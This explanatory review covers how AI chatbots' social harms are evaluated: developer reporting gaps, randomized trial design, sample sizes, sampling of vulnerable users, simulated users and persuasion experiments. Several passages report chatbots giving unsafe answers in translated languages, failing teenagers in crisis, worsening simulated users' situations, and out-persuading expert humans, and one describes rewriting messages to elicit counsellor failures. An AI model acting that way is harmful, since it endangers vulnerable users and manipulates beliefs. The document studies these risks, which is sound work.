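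Several of the reasons were commercial or political. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said companies often run these evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. The same person described bias as "not a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a "touchy subject", so companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing.

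Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention for much the same reason. Developers and outsiders reported on it more consistently than on any other category. One interviewee explained that companies worry about their reputations and see toxic output as a corporate risk, while unequal performance between groups is less obviously a risk to them.

Other obstacles were practical. Some interviewees said that good tests for bias do not exist because bias depends so much on context, and that designing new ones takes a lot of time. A non-profit developer lacked the staff. Another non-profit rented its computers and could not always find out where the data centre was, which it needed to know to estimate its environmental impact.

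Reuel and colleagues use the history of reporting to separate these explanations. Developers once published detailed environmental figures and then mostly stopped, so difficulty cannot be the main reason they no longer report them. Reuel and colleagues think privacy and data workers' working conditions are different, because reliable methods for evaluating them are lacking. Labour is the least reported category, mentioned in only about 12% of developers' reports. I would add that a lack of methods is partly a result of a lack of interest, since companies rarely pay to develop a test they do not intend to run.

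### What a count can prove

A tally of evaluations counts each one equally, whether it is a benchmark built in two weeks or a trial that followed users for a year. Suppose a field has 86 benchmarks that took two weeks each, 9 experiments with users that took 20 weeks each, and 5 studies of society that took 50 weeks each. The benchmarks are 86% of the evaluations but only about 29% of the work (172 of 602 weeks). A tally can also understate how much everyday testing looks only at the model, because a benchmark that developers run on a hundred models still counts once.

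*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) counts benchmark questions rather than evaluations, and sorts them by the large-scale dangers, or "systemic risks", named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It assigns 171,846 questions, or 88.2% of the total, to harmful manipulation. This overstates the coverage, because 104,640 of those questions test whether a model makes things up. Getting a fact wrong is not manipulation, and none of these questions measures whether a person changed their mind.

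Sorting evaluations by layer also takes judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Google asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The study belongs at the capability layer because the experts only marked the answers and nobody tested what a person could do with them, but someone classifying it quickly might put it under human interaction because people took part. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved human data. The similarity to DeepMind's 9.1% is a coincidence, because the conference figure covers AI research in general and human data can come from people who never used the AI as ordinary users would.

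Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of effects on people and society, including trust, inequality and jobs, because these effects depend on how a model is deployed and are harder for its developer to assess in advance. An excellent year-long study of whether a company's chatbot made people lonelier would therefore not have changed the company's score. The survey is good evidence about bias, privacy, costs and labour in developers' reports, but it cannot show whether the 9.1% or the 5.3% has grown.

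The surveys cannot count tests that companies keep private, and they do not establish whether the evaluations were any good. Rauh and colleagues did no quality control on their collection, and Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a source reported its evaluation, not whether the method was sound.

### Is the imbalance a fault?

A healthy field would probably still have far more capability tests than any other kind of evaluation, so the three layers do not need equal shares. Developers release new models constantly and need to test each one, and benchmarks are easy to rerun. The findings of a careful experiment on why people trust confident answers may apply to many chatbots. Labour market studies usually cannot separate the effects of one company's model from another's, so it would make little sense to require one for every release.

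Rauh and colleagues say that their counts of evaluations are not enough to judge how well a risk is covered. They say a count of zero for some combination of risk and type of output is still informative, because it means there is no ready-made way to test for it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has adequately studied a particular harm where it would appear than to count evaluations. A company deciding whether to offer a companion chatbot to teenagers could have fifty benchmarks of offensive language and still know nothing about whether teenagers come to depend on it. Adding fifty more would make its share of capability tests look worse, but the problem would still be the missing study of teenagers.

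By that standard, some of the imbalance is a fault. Outsiders have done much of the work on bias and unequal performance that developers neglected, and they could run more experiments with users if they had the money. But they cannot supply the missing facts about electricity use or data labelers' pay, which only the developer, and sometimes its suppliers, has. Where companies withhold those facts because the subject is awkward, more outside evaluations will not help much, but a rule requiring disclosure probably would.

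## How a randomized study of AI users is built

A randomized controlled trial is the most reliable way to learn whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI, then compare the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules for such trials from medicine, psychology and economics. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials or were running them. Trials that measure how AI affects people's performance on a task are often called "human uplift studies", although AI makes people perform worse in some of them.

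Suppose researchers suspect that a chatbot steers people towards bad investments. They ask volunteers to choose one of five savings funds, one of which charges high fees for no extra benefit, and count how many pick that fund.

### The question

The researchers have to settle their exact question, because a trial can answer only a narrow one. This trial can show whether having the chatbot changes which fund people choose in a single sitting, but not what they would do with their own savings or after a year of daily use. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that safety studies often blur this distinction. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will achieve with it after years of practice, but a trial shows what they achieve with it now.

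### The control group

The control group consists of the participants who do not get the AI under test. What they get instead determines what the result means. Suppose 20% of people with the chatbot pick the high-fee fund. With invented figures, four control groups would lead to four different findings:

| What the control group has | Share picking the high-fee fund | Finding about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
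| No help | 30% | It protects people from the bad fund |
| Internet search | 10% | It doubles the number of bad choices |
| The previous model | 20% | It is no worse than the old version |
| A human adviser | 5% | It leads to four times as many bad choices |

All four findings could be true of the same chatbot. A bank thinking of replacing its advisers needs the comparison with an adviser. A regulator interested in marginal risk needs the comparison with internet search, because most people choosing a fund already have some help. In a trial of dangerous abilities, a control group without help would exaggerate the danger, because the measured effect of the AI would include help that a search engine could have supplied.

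The ordinary alternative also keeps changing. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual shift. If each of five successive models raises the share of bad choices by two points, none of the comparisons looks alarming, but the total rise is ten points. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

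### Random assignment

If participants chose their own group, enthusiasts would pick the chatbot, and they might also be younger or more willing to take risks with money. Any difference in their choices could be due to age or temperament. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the groups alike, on average, in every respect, including traits nobody thought to measure. Small groups can still end up lopsided by chance, so researchers often sort people by their experience with AI and randomize within each level.

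Researchers don't have to randomize individuals. In a school, pupils with the chatbot will show its answers to friends who don't have it, so it makes more sense to assign whole classes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomized tasks in a study of experienced developers. Each developer listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided which ones they could use AI for. METR could then compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less.

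### The task

Researchers have to limit what participants can do so that they can score the results, which makes a negative finding hard to interpret. Someone planning a cyberattack can choose among many methods, but a trial can test only a few, and a model that gives no help with those might help with others. An interviewee working on cybersecurity worried that if the practice networks did not resemble real ones, nobody would have reason to care about any uplift measured on them.

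*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, acknowledges that there may be no single best task. Under the standard, evaluators should disclose how they designed the task and why they chose it, as far as they can without revealing dangerous information.

### What people believe, decide and do

In the savings trial, researchers could measure belief by asking participants which fund they think is best. They could measure a decision by having participants choose a fund for £50 of real money. Or they could measure action by checking three months later where participants had put their own savings.

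Belief is the easiest outcome to measure. Thousands of people can answer a question online within minutes of talking to a chatbot, and a scale from 0 to 100 can detect small shifts. But belief is the weakest evidence of harm. An answer has no consequences for the participant, it may reflect a guess about what the researchers want to hear, and the change may fade within days. Even a lasting belief leads to harm only if the person acts on it. For example, someone convinced that a fund is excellent may never open an account, or a relative may talk them out of it.

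Beliefs are still worth measuring, because a chatbot that does not change what people believe is unlikely to cause harms that depend on persuading them. But a person may follow advice without forming an opinion about it, and a survey of beliefs would miss that.

People's reports about their own performance have a similar weakness. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting studies of people working with AI, separates effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. A user can be very satisfied with a chatbot that led them to the wrong fund. Some of METR's developers said AI made them much faster, but METR had found in an earlier trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

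### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of people with internet search pick the high-fee fund, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 20% among people with the chatbot. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is

n per group = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two shares. The 7.84 reflects two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, which means the observed gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, which takes another 0.84 standard errors. The true gap therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors wide, and 2.8 squared is 7.84.

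For a rise from 10% to 20%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the squared gap is 0.01, so each group needs 7.84 × 25 = 196 people. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracket is 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so each group needs about 431. The share doubles in both cases, but the second needs more people because its gap is half as wide and the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 people per group.

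Randomizing whole classes or workplaces raises the number of participants needed further, because people in the same group tend to be alike. With classes of 30, and 5% of the variation in outcomes lying between classes, the number needed rises from 196 to about 480.

Many trials are much smaller than this. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the median had 110 participants. If researchers split 110 people into two equal groups, they can reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it is to at least about 31%. Studies that score performance on a scale, or test each person several times, can use fewer people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that had 8, 10, 30 and 57 participants.

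Small studies can be useful because researchers can watch each participant closely and learn how uplift comes about and how different people work with AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) emphasizes this kind of understanding, though it acknowledges that a larger study is better if all else is equal. A handful of participants cannot show how often an AI would help other people.

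Researchers also disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missed dangers, so they keep the 5% threshold and ask for 95% power. In the savings trial, the stricter threshold would need about 333 people per group and the higher power about 325. Since the sample sizes are so close, the choice should depend on which error would do more damage. In a trial of weapons knowledge, a missed danger would do more damage, so Vaccaro and colleagues' approach is better.

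### Running the trial

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got the drug. This is called blinding, and it keeps people's hopes from affecting the result. It rarely works in studies of AI, because people know when they are using a chatbot. Some will trust it too much because they have heard how good it is, and some in the control group will get discouraged or work harder to compete with it. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing which group each participant was in. But people also have expectations of AI in ordinary life, so whether to treat the effects of those expectations as a distortion depends on what the researchers want to measure.

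Drop-out can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. If careless people get bored and leave the control group, those who remain will choose better funds on average, and the chatbot will look worse than it is. To limit this bias, researchers usually analyse everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did afterwards, and where possible collect results from people who left.

METR had a version of this problem in its second study of programmers, which began in August 2025. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers returning from its first study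 and by 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a slowdown. METR believes the true gain is probably larger and is redesigning the study.

Control participants may also secretly use AI, and a chatbot is much easier to get than an experimental drug in a medical trial. Suppose a fifth of the control group does so and makes bad choices as often as the chatbot group. The control group's rate of bad choices then rises from 10% to 12%, the measured gap shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, and the trial needs about 325 people per group instead of 196. If the researchers know what share of the control group used a chatbot, they can divide the eight points by 0.8 to recover the ten, provided that group assignment affects choices only through chatbot use.

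Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants laptops that block AI websites, monitoring what the control group uses, and letting people admit at the end that they cheated without losing their payment. Paying people for good results makes the task more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Follow-up means measuring participants again after the trial. An effect on beliefs may be gone a week later, and emotional dependence may take months to develop. Among the examples Ma and colleagues give, studies described as long-term range from a three-day session to a six-month deployment.

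### The analysis

Before collecting data, careful researchers pre-register their study by publishing their question, main outcome, sample size and method of analysis. Without pre-registration, they could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever one changed. Even if the chatbot affected none of them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the 5% significance test, assuming the outcomes were independent. Publishing some protocols would help attackers, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a confidential register for them.

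Researchers can also record what experts expect a trial to find. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), says this made the results more informative in a laboratory trial of beginners, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the experts had predicted a different result, so policymakers could see that they had learned something new from the trial.

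A result should include the size of the effect and a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose the savings trial had only 100 people per group, and 10 picked the bad fund with internet search and 12 with the chatbot. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from about 7 percentage points lower with the chatbot to 11 points higher, so the chatbot might have no effect or might double the rate. To claim that it is safe, the researchers would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit they set in advance.

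*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a result without exaggerating it. Using it, researchers running a trial with 200 people per group might write that, among adults choosing a savings fund in a one-hour session, access to the chatbot raised the share picking the high-fee fund by 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 17) compared with internet search. More evidence would be needed to tell whether the chatbot would have the same effect on people investing a pension.

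### Where the method breaks

Companies replace models faster than researchers can finish trials. Righetti counted four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies poverty, warns that a trial can take two years or longer from planning to final results, and the model may no longer be available by then. Models can also change during a trial without notice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw what was supposedly the same model begin to refuse more requests. Such a change can distort the comparison between groups if it reaches only some participants. The comparison can still be fair if everyone gets the change at once, but the results then describe a changing product. Researchers can ask the developer to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study, though the developer may say no.

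Making a trial more realistic tends to make it harder to control. In a supervised one-hour session, participants can't easily cheat and the model is unlikely to change, but an hour on an unfamiliar task is very different from using a chatbot in daily life. Over three months at home, participants behave more naturally, but they also talk to each other, drop out and try other AIs.

Users may not have had time to learn how to use the model. An interviewee at an AI company expected that a complete beginner would show little uplift but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Researchers can offer training first, but they then learn more about what people could do with the model and less about what the public does with it today.

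### Comparing one model with the next

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

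Every participant gets an AI, so nobody has to work without one, and they all get the same task, so nobody can leave out the tasks where AI helps most. However, the trial has no control group without AI, so it can show that Fable 5 was faster than Opus 4.6 on this script, but not how much either model helps compared with working alone. This can be a serious gap for safety, because if two chatbots both double the number of people who pick the bad fund, a trial comparing them will show no difference.

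A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes measuring how long people take with the latest model on tasks whose duration without AI researchers have already estimated. It puts the cost of 50 tasks averaging an hour each at roughly $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. The main weakness is the reliance on these estimates, since nobody in the study works without AI. Also, once a model can finish a task almost alone, the task no longer measures much about the person using the model, and replacing it makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

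Righetti suggests running thorough trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. He limits this to releases that companies can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model they host. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests that researchers use companies' existing staggered launches. Companies often release a feature to some users before others, and if the order is unrelated to who the users are, the people still waiting can serve as a control group.

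## Which people are tested, and who is left out

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar to each other, but not necessarily to the people who will use the product. A chatbot often affects some people more than others, so researchers can't just study whoever is easiest to recruit. For example, a chatbot that steers people towards a high-fee savings fund might barely influence accountants but strongly influence people who have never invested. A trial of accountants would find the chatbot nearly harmless and miss its effect on first-time investors.

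### Where participants come from

Many studies of AI users recruit through online panels, websites such as Prolific where people sign up for paid research. Researchers can find hundreds of participants in a day and screen them by age, country or job. But panel members need spare time and some ease with computers, and screening can narrow the group further. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked 100 Prolific members for each of eight topics what they would tell a chatbot about themselves when seeking advice. Everyone had to live in the United States and use chatbots regularly, so the study left out first-time users, such as someone who turns to a chatbot after losing a job.

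University researchers often recruit students, who are nearby and may take part for course credit. Most are young and used to reading instructions carefully, so studying them could understate how often the public misreads a chatbot's answer. Companies can test an unreleased product on their own employees without revealing it to outsiders, but employees know what the product is meant to do, and some will hesitate to criticise a colleague's work.

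A product's actual users are the right people to study, but researchers can usually reach them only after release and with the company's help. By then, users who had a bad experience may have left. Sampling conversations instead of people gives heavy users more weight. If one person has 50 conversations a week and ten others have five each, half of the conversations come from that one person.

Medicine has often tested drugs and devices on people who don't represent everyone who will use them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that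 the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Language can exclude people from AI tests in the same way. Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests to a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts in the other languages. A classifier labelled the answers and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so the exact rates are doubtful. But the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and an English-only test would have missed it.

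### Correcting a lopsided sample

Researchers can adjust for an imbalance they know about. Suppose they recruit 1,000 panel members to try a chatbot that gives advice about borrowing, and count how many choose a loan they could not afford. Only 5% of the panel have serious debts, compared with 15% of the chatbot's users. With invented figures:

| Group | Participants | Chose a bad loan | Rate | Share of panel | Share of users |
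|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious debts | 950 | 19 | 2% | 95% | 85% |
| Serious debts | 50 | 10 | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |

The raw rate of 2.9% underestimates the rate among the chatbot's users. Reweighting multiplies each group's rate by its share of users and adds the results, which gives 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.7%. This is the same as counting each participant with serious debts three times and each of the others about 0.9 times.

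The corrected figure depends heavily on just 50 people. With 10 bad choices out of 50, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, so the overall rate could be between 3.4% and 6.7% even if the other group's rate were known exactly. Stratified sampling reduces this uncertainty by fixing in advance how many people to recruit from each group. With 500 people in each, a result of 20% among those with serious debts would have an interval of about 17% to 24%. The raw rate across both groups would be 11% because people in debt would be heavily overrepresented, so the researchers would still have to reweight it to get 4.7%.

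Reweighting needs accurate figures for the share of users in each group, which often only the company has. It also assumes that panel members with debts behave like other people with debts, although someone working two jobs to pay off a loan is less likely to fill in surveys. If a group is missing from the sample, reweighting cannot correct for its absence. Even a correct average can hide harm to one group. A company might accept an average rate of 4.7% without noticing that one in five people in debt ended up with a bad loan.

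### One answer, several kinds of user

Safety scores have the same problem when the person scoring an answer pictures an average reader. Kempermann and colleagues tested how much a score changes when the scorer knows who asked. They collected Reddit posts seeking advice on health and money, used language models to turn them into general questions, and chose six for each of eight topics, including debt, home buying, dieting and substance use. One question was how to choose between paying off debt and investing.

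Kempermann and colleagues recruited people on Prolific who had a postgraduate degree and reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each one using 14 factors, including age, income, debts, health, family situation and skill with technology. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. The researchers kept three profiles for each level and topic, 72 in all.

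They put the questions, without any personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. In the context-blind condition, o3 saw only the question and the answer. In the context-aware condition, it also saw the profile of the person asking. The answers were identical, so any difference in scores came from adding the profile.

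Without a profile, o3 rated the answers safe, at about 5 out of 7. For people with low vulnerability, the profile left the score at 5 or raised it to 6. For people with medium vulnerability, the score changed little for financial advice but fell to about 4 for health advice. For highly vulnerable people, it fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both subjects.

Users might mention some of these circumstances themselves, which could improve the chatbot's answer. Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second study by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They started either with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or with those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. The order made no significant difference, partly because the two groups had largely chosen the same facts. For highly vulnerable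 users, the context-aware score rose from 3 to nearly 4 but remained about a point below the context-blind score.

The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not check o3's scores against those of human experts. They also told o3, in the context-aware condition, that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggested, and that users with low vulnerability may score one point higher. This could explain about half of the two-point fall in the first study and all of the remaining gap in the second. Better evidence comes from people with medium vulnerability, for whom the instructions included no adjustment but whose scores for health advice still fell by about a point. The study gives good reason to tell evaluators who the user is, but its figures are not a reliable measure of how dangerous the advice was, and nobody in the study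 acted on any of it.

### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss a serious harm if it is rare. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 randomly chosen users and none of them comes to harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1000

The chance of seeing no cases falls to 5% when the true rate is about 0.3%, so a study that finds none is compatible with a true rate up to about that level. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of participants and gives nearly the same answer.

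OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.3% of a billion users were harmed, that would be three million people. To show that the rate of harm was below one in 100,000, researchers would need to study about 300,000 people and find no cases, and even then up to 10,000 of the billion users could be harmed.

The three million is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the limit holds only if the sample is random, the study lasts long enough for the harm to develop, and researchers would recognise the harm. If a chatbot endangers only people with psychosis and the researchers screened them out, finding no cases among 1,000 participants sets no limit on how many users could be harmed. For harms that also occur without AI, such as depression, researchers also need a control group, and therefore many more participants.

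### People in crisis and teenagers

The users most likely to come to harm are often the ones researchers can't recruit. In the United States, federal rules generally require a parent's permission for research on children and allow more than minimal risk only in narrow circumstances. Ethics committees usually expect researchers to exclude people in an acute mental health crisis, since it would be hard to justify randomly assigning a suicidal person to a chatbot that might make things worse. These restrictions protect participants, but people kept out of a study can still use the chatbot at home without that protection.

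OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users reported at the time, this would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap. If the shares are still the same among a billion users, 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania.

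OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the estimates. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are at risk, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 2,200 people, nearly half of them by mistake, and the estimated rate would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%. The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone, because people may turn to it when they are already in distress.

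Published averages of teenagers' chatbot use reveal little about the teenagers most at risk. OpenAI reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026), but even 1% would be 10,000 in every million. Trials of emotional reliance on chatbots have mostly recruited adults, so they provide only weak evidence about how chatbots affect these teenagers.

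Testers can pose as teenagers instead. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, sent more than 4,000 prompts from teenage accounts before and after OpenAI introduced a teen mode in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT in teen mode failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have. Accounts registered as adults never switched to teen mode, even when testers told the chatbot they were 13. OpenAI's figures on teenagers may therefore leave out some who lied about their age.

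The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no parent account received an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still received no timely alert. Both may be partly right, and a family that links its accounts during a crisis would face the same delay. Tests like these can show how the product responds to a scripted message, but not whether a real teenager would write that message or call the helpline.

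### Substitutes for people researchers can't recruit

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had language models play ten people with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated how safely the chatbot behaved in each conversation. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that ran the study. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model acting as judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

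These figures support the scoring method, but they are not evidence that the simulated users behaved like suicidal people. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well the conversations reflected the intended level of risk. This is a concern because, in a trial of medical advice, simulated patients did not predict how real people would do.

Some simulations search for failures on purpose. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used 58 profiles of therapy clients and had a model rewrite the client's messages, up to five times, until the AI counsellor made a clinically significant mistake. This succeeded in 91% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the counsellor model. Such failures are therefore easy to find deliberately, but the study doesn't measure how often real clients would encounter them.

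Researchers can also build tests from harm that has already happened. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, collected 18 reported cases, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. One involved a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who set out to meet a chatbot he believed was a real woman, and died after a fall on the way. They used GPT-5 to vary the cases by age, gender and income, which produced 2,160 scenarios. For each scenario, GPT-5 then wrote messages from a user whose condition got steadily worse. Four models replied, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply improved or worsened the situation.

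About 37% of the replies made things worse, but results varied widely by model. GPT-5 improved the situation in about 87% of its replies, while Euryale, a model popular for role-play, did so in about 26%. Replies to elderly users had 23.5% lower odds of helping than replies to other adults, but GPT-5 wrote the users' messages for every age group, so the difference may partly reflect how it portrays elderly people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the variation to users' characteristics. This is compatible with the finding in *Safe for Whom?* that vulnerability matters a great deal, because every simulated user here was heading for a crisis and there was no low-risk group for comparison.

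Basing the 18 scenarios on real cases makes them more plausible than invented ones, although some rest on claims in lawsuits. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, which is a bigger problem because the simulated person got worse whatever the chatbot replied. The study could therefore measure how good each reply was, but not whether a good one would have calmed the person. The sample also leaves out harms that nobody has reported.

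Expert reviewers can judge whether an answer meets professional standards. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a study in which licensed professionals rated AI answers to questions from real patients rather than invented users. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on its changes to GPT-5, and reviewers found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also read the answers calmly and with professional knowledge, unlike a frightened user.

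These test results don't show how many users in crisis ChatGPT fails. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated test found that the updated GPT-5 followed the company's standards 91% of the time. Applying the other 9% to the estimated 1.5 million people would give 135,000 a week, but OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests are not representative of average use. The real failure rate could be much lower. It could also be higher among people who express distress in ways the test didn't include.

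## What experiments show about beliefs and emotional reliance

Most experiments on how chatbots change beliefs and feelings recruit adults through online panels, so they provide little information about the people in crisis whom researchers exclude from trials. They are the best evidence available for other users. Their results depend heavily on how long the experiment lasts and on whether people would have had the conversation without being paid.

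### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given, while control participants talked to the model about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

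A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), varied the AI's instructions to find out why this works. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by about 12 points, not detectably less than the standard version. An AI told to persuade without using evidence lowered belief much less. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, similar dialogues durably reduced antisemitic beliefs and improved people's opinion of Jews.

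These changes are a benefit only because the AI's claims were accurate. In the original study, a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading. Checking claims tests only the model, so it could not have predicted that believers would be persuaded, and many psychologists had expected that they would not be. But the fact-check was necessary to call the change an improvement, because Costello and others have since shown that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

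### One conversation against expert persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 models about British political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a fixed message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Other experiments also found that short chats could be more persuasive than political advertising. In American trials, conversations of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign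 advertisements.

Advertisements are an easy benchmark to beat, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had a record of changing minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

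| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

To give the debaters every advantage they could, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The gap between the debaters and the AI in the same study shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

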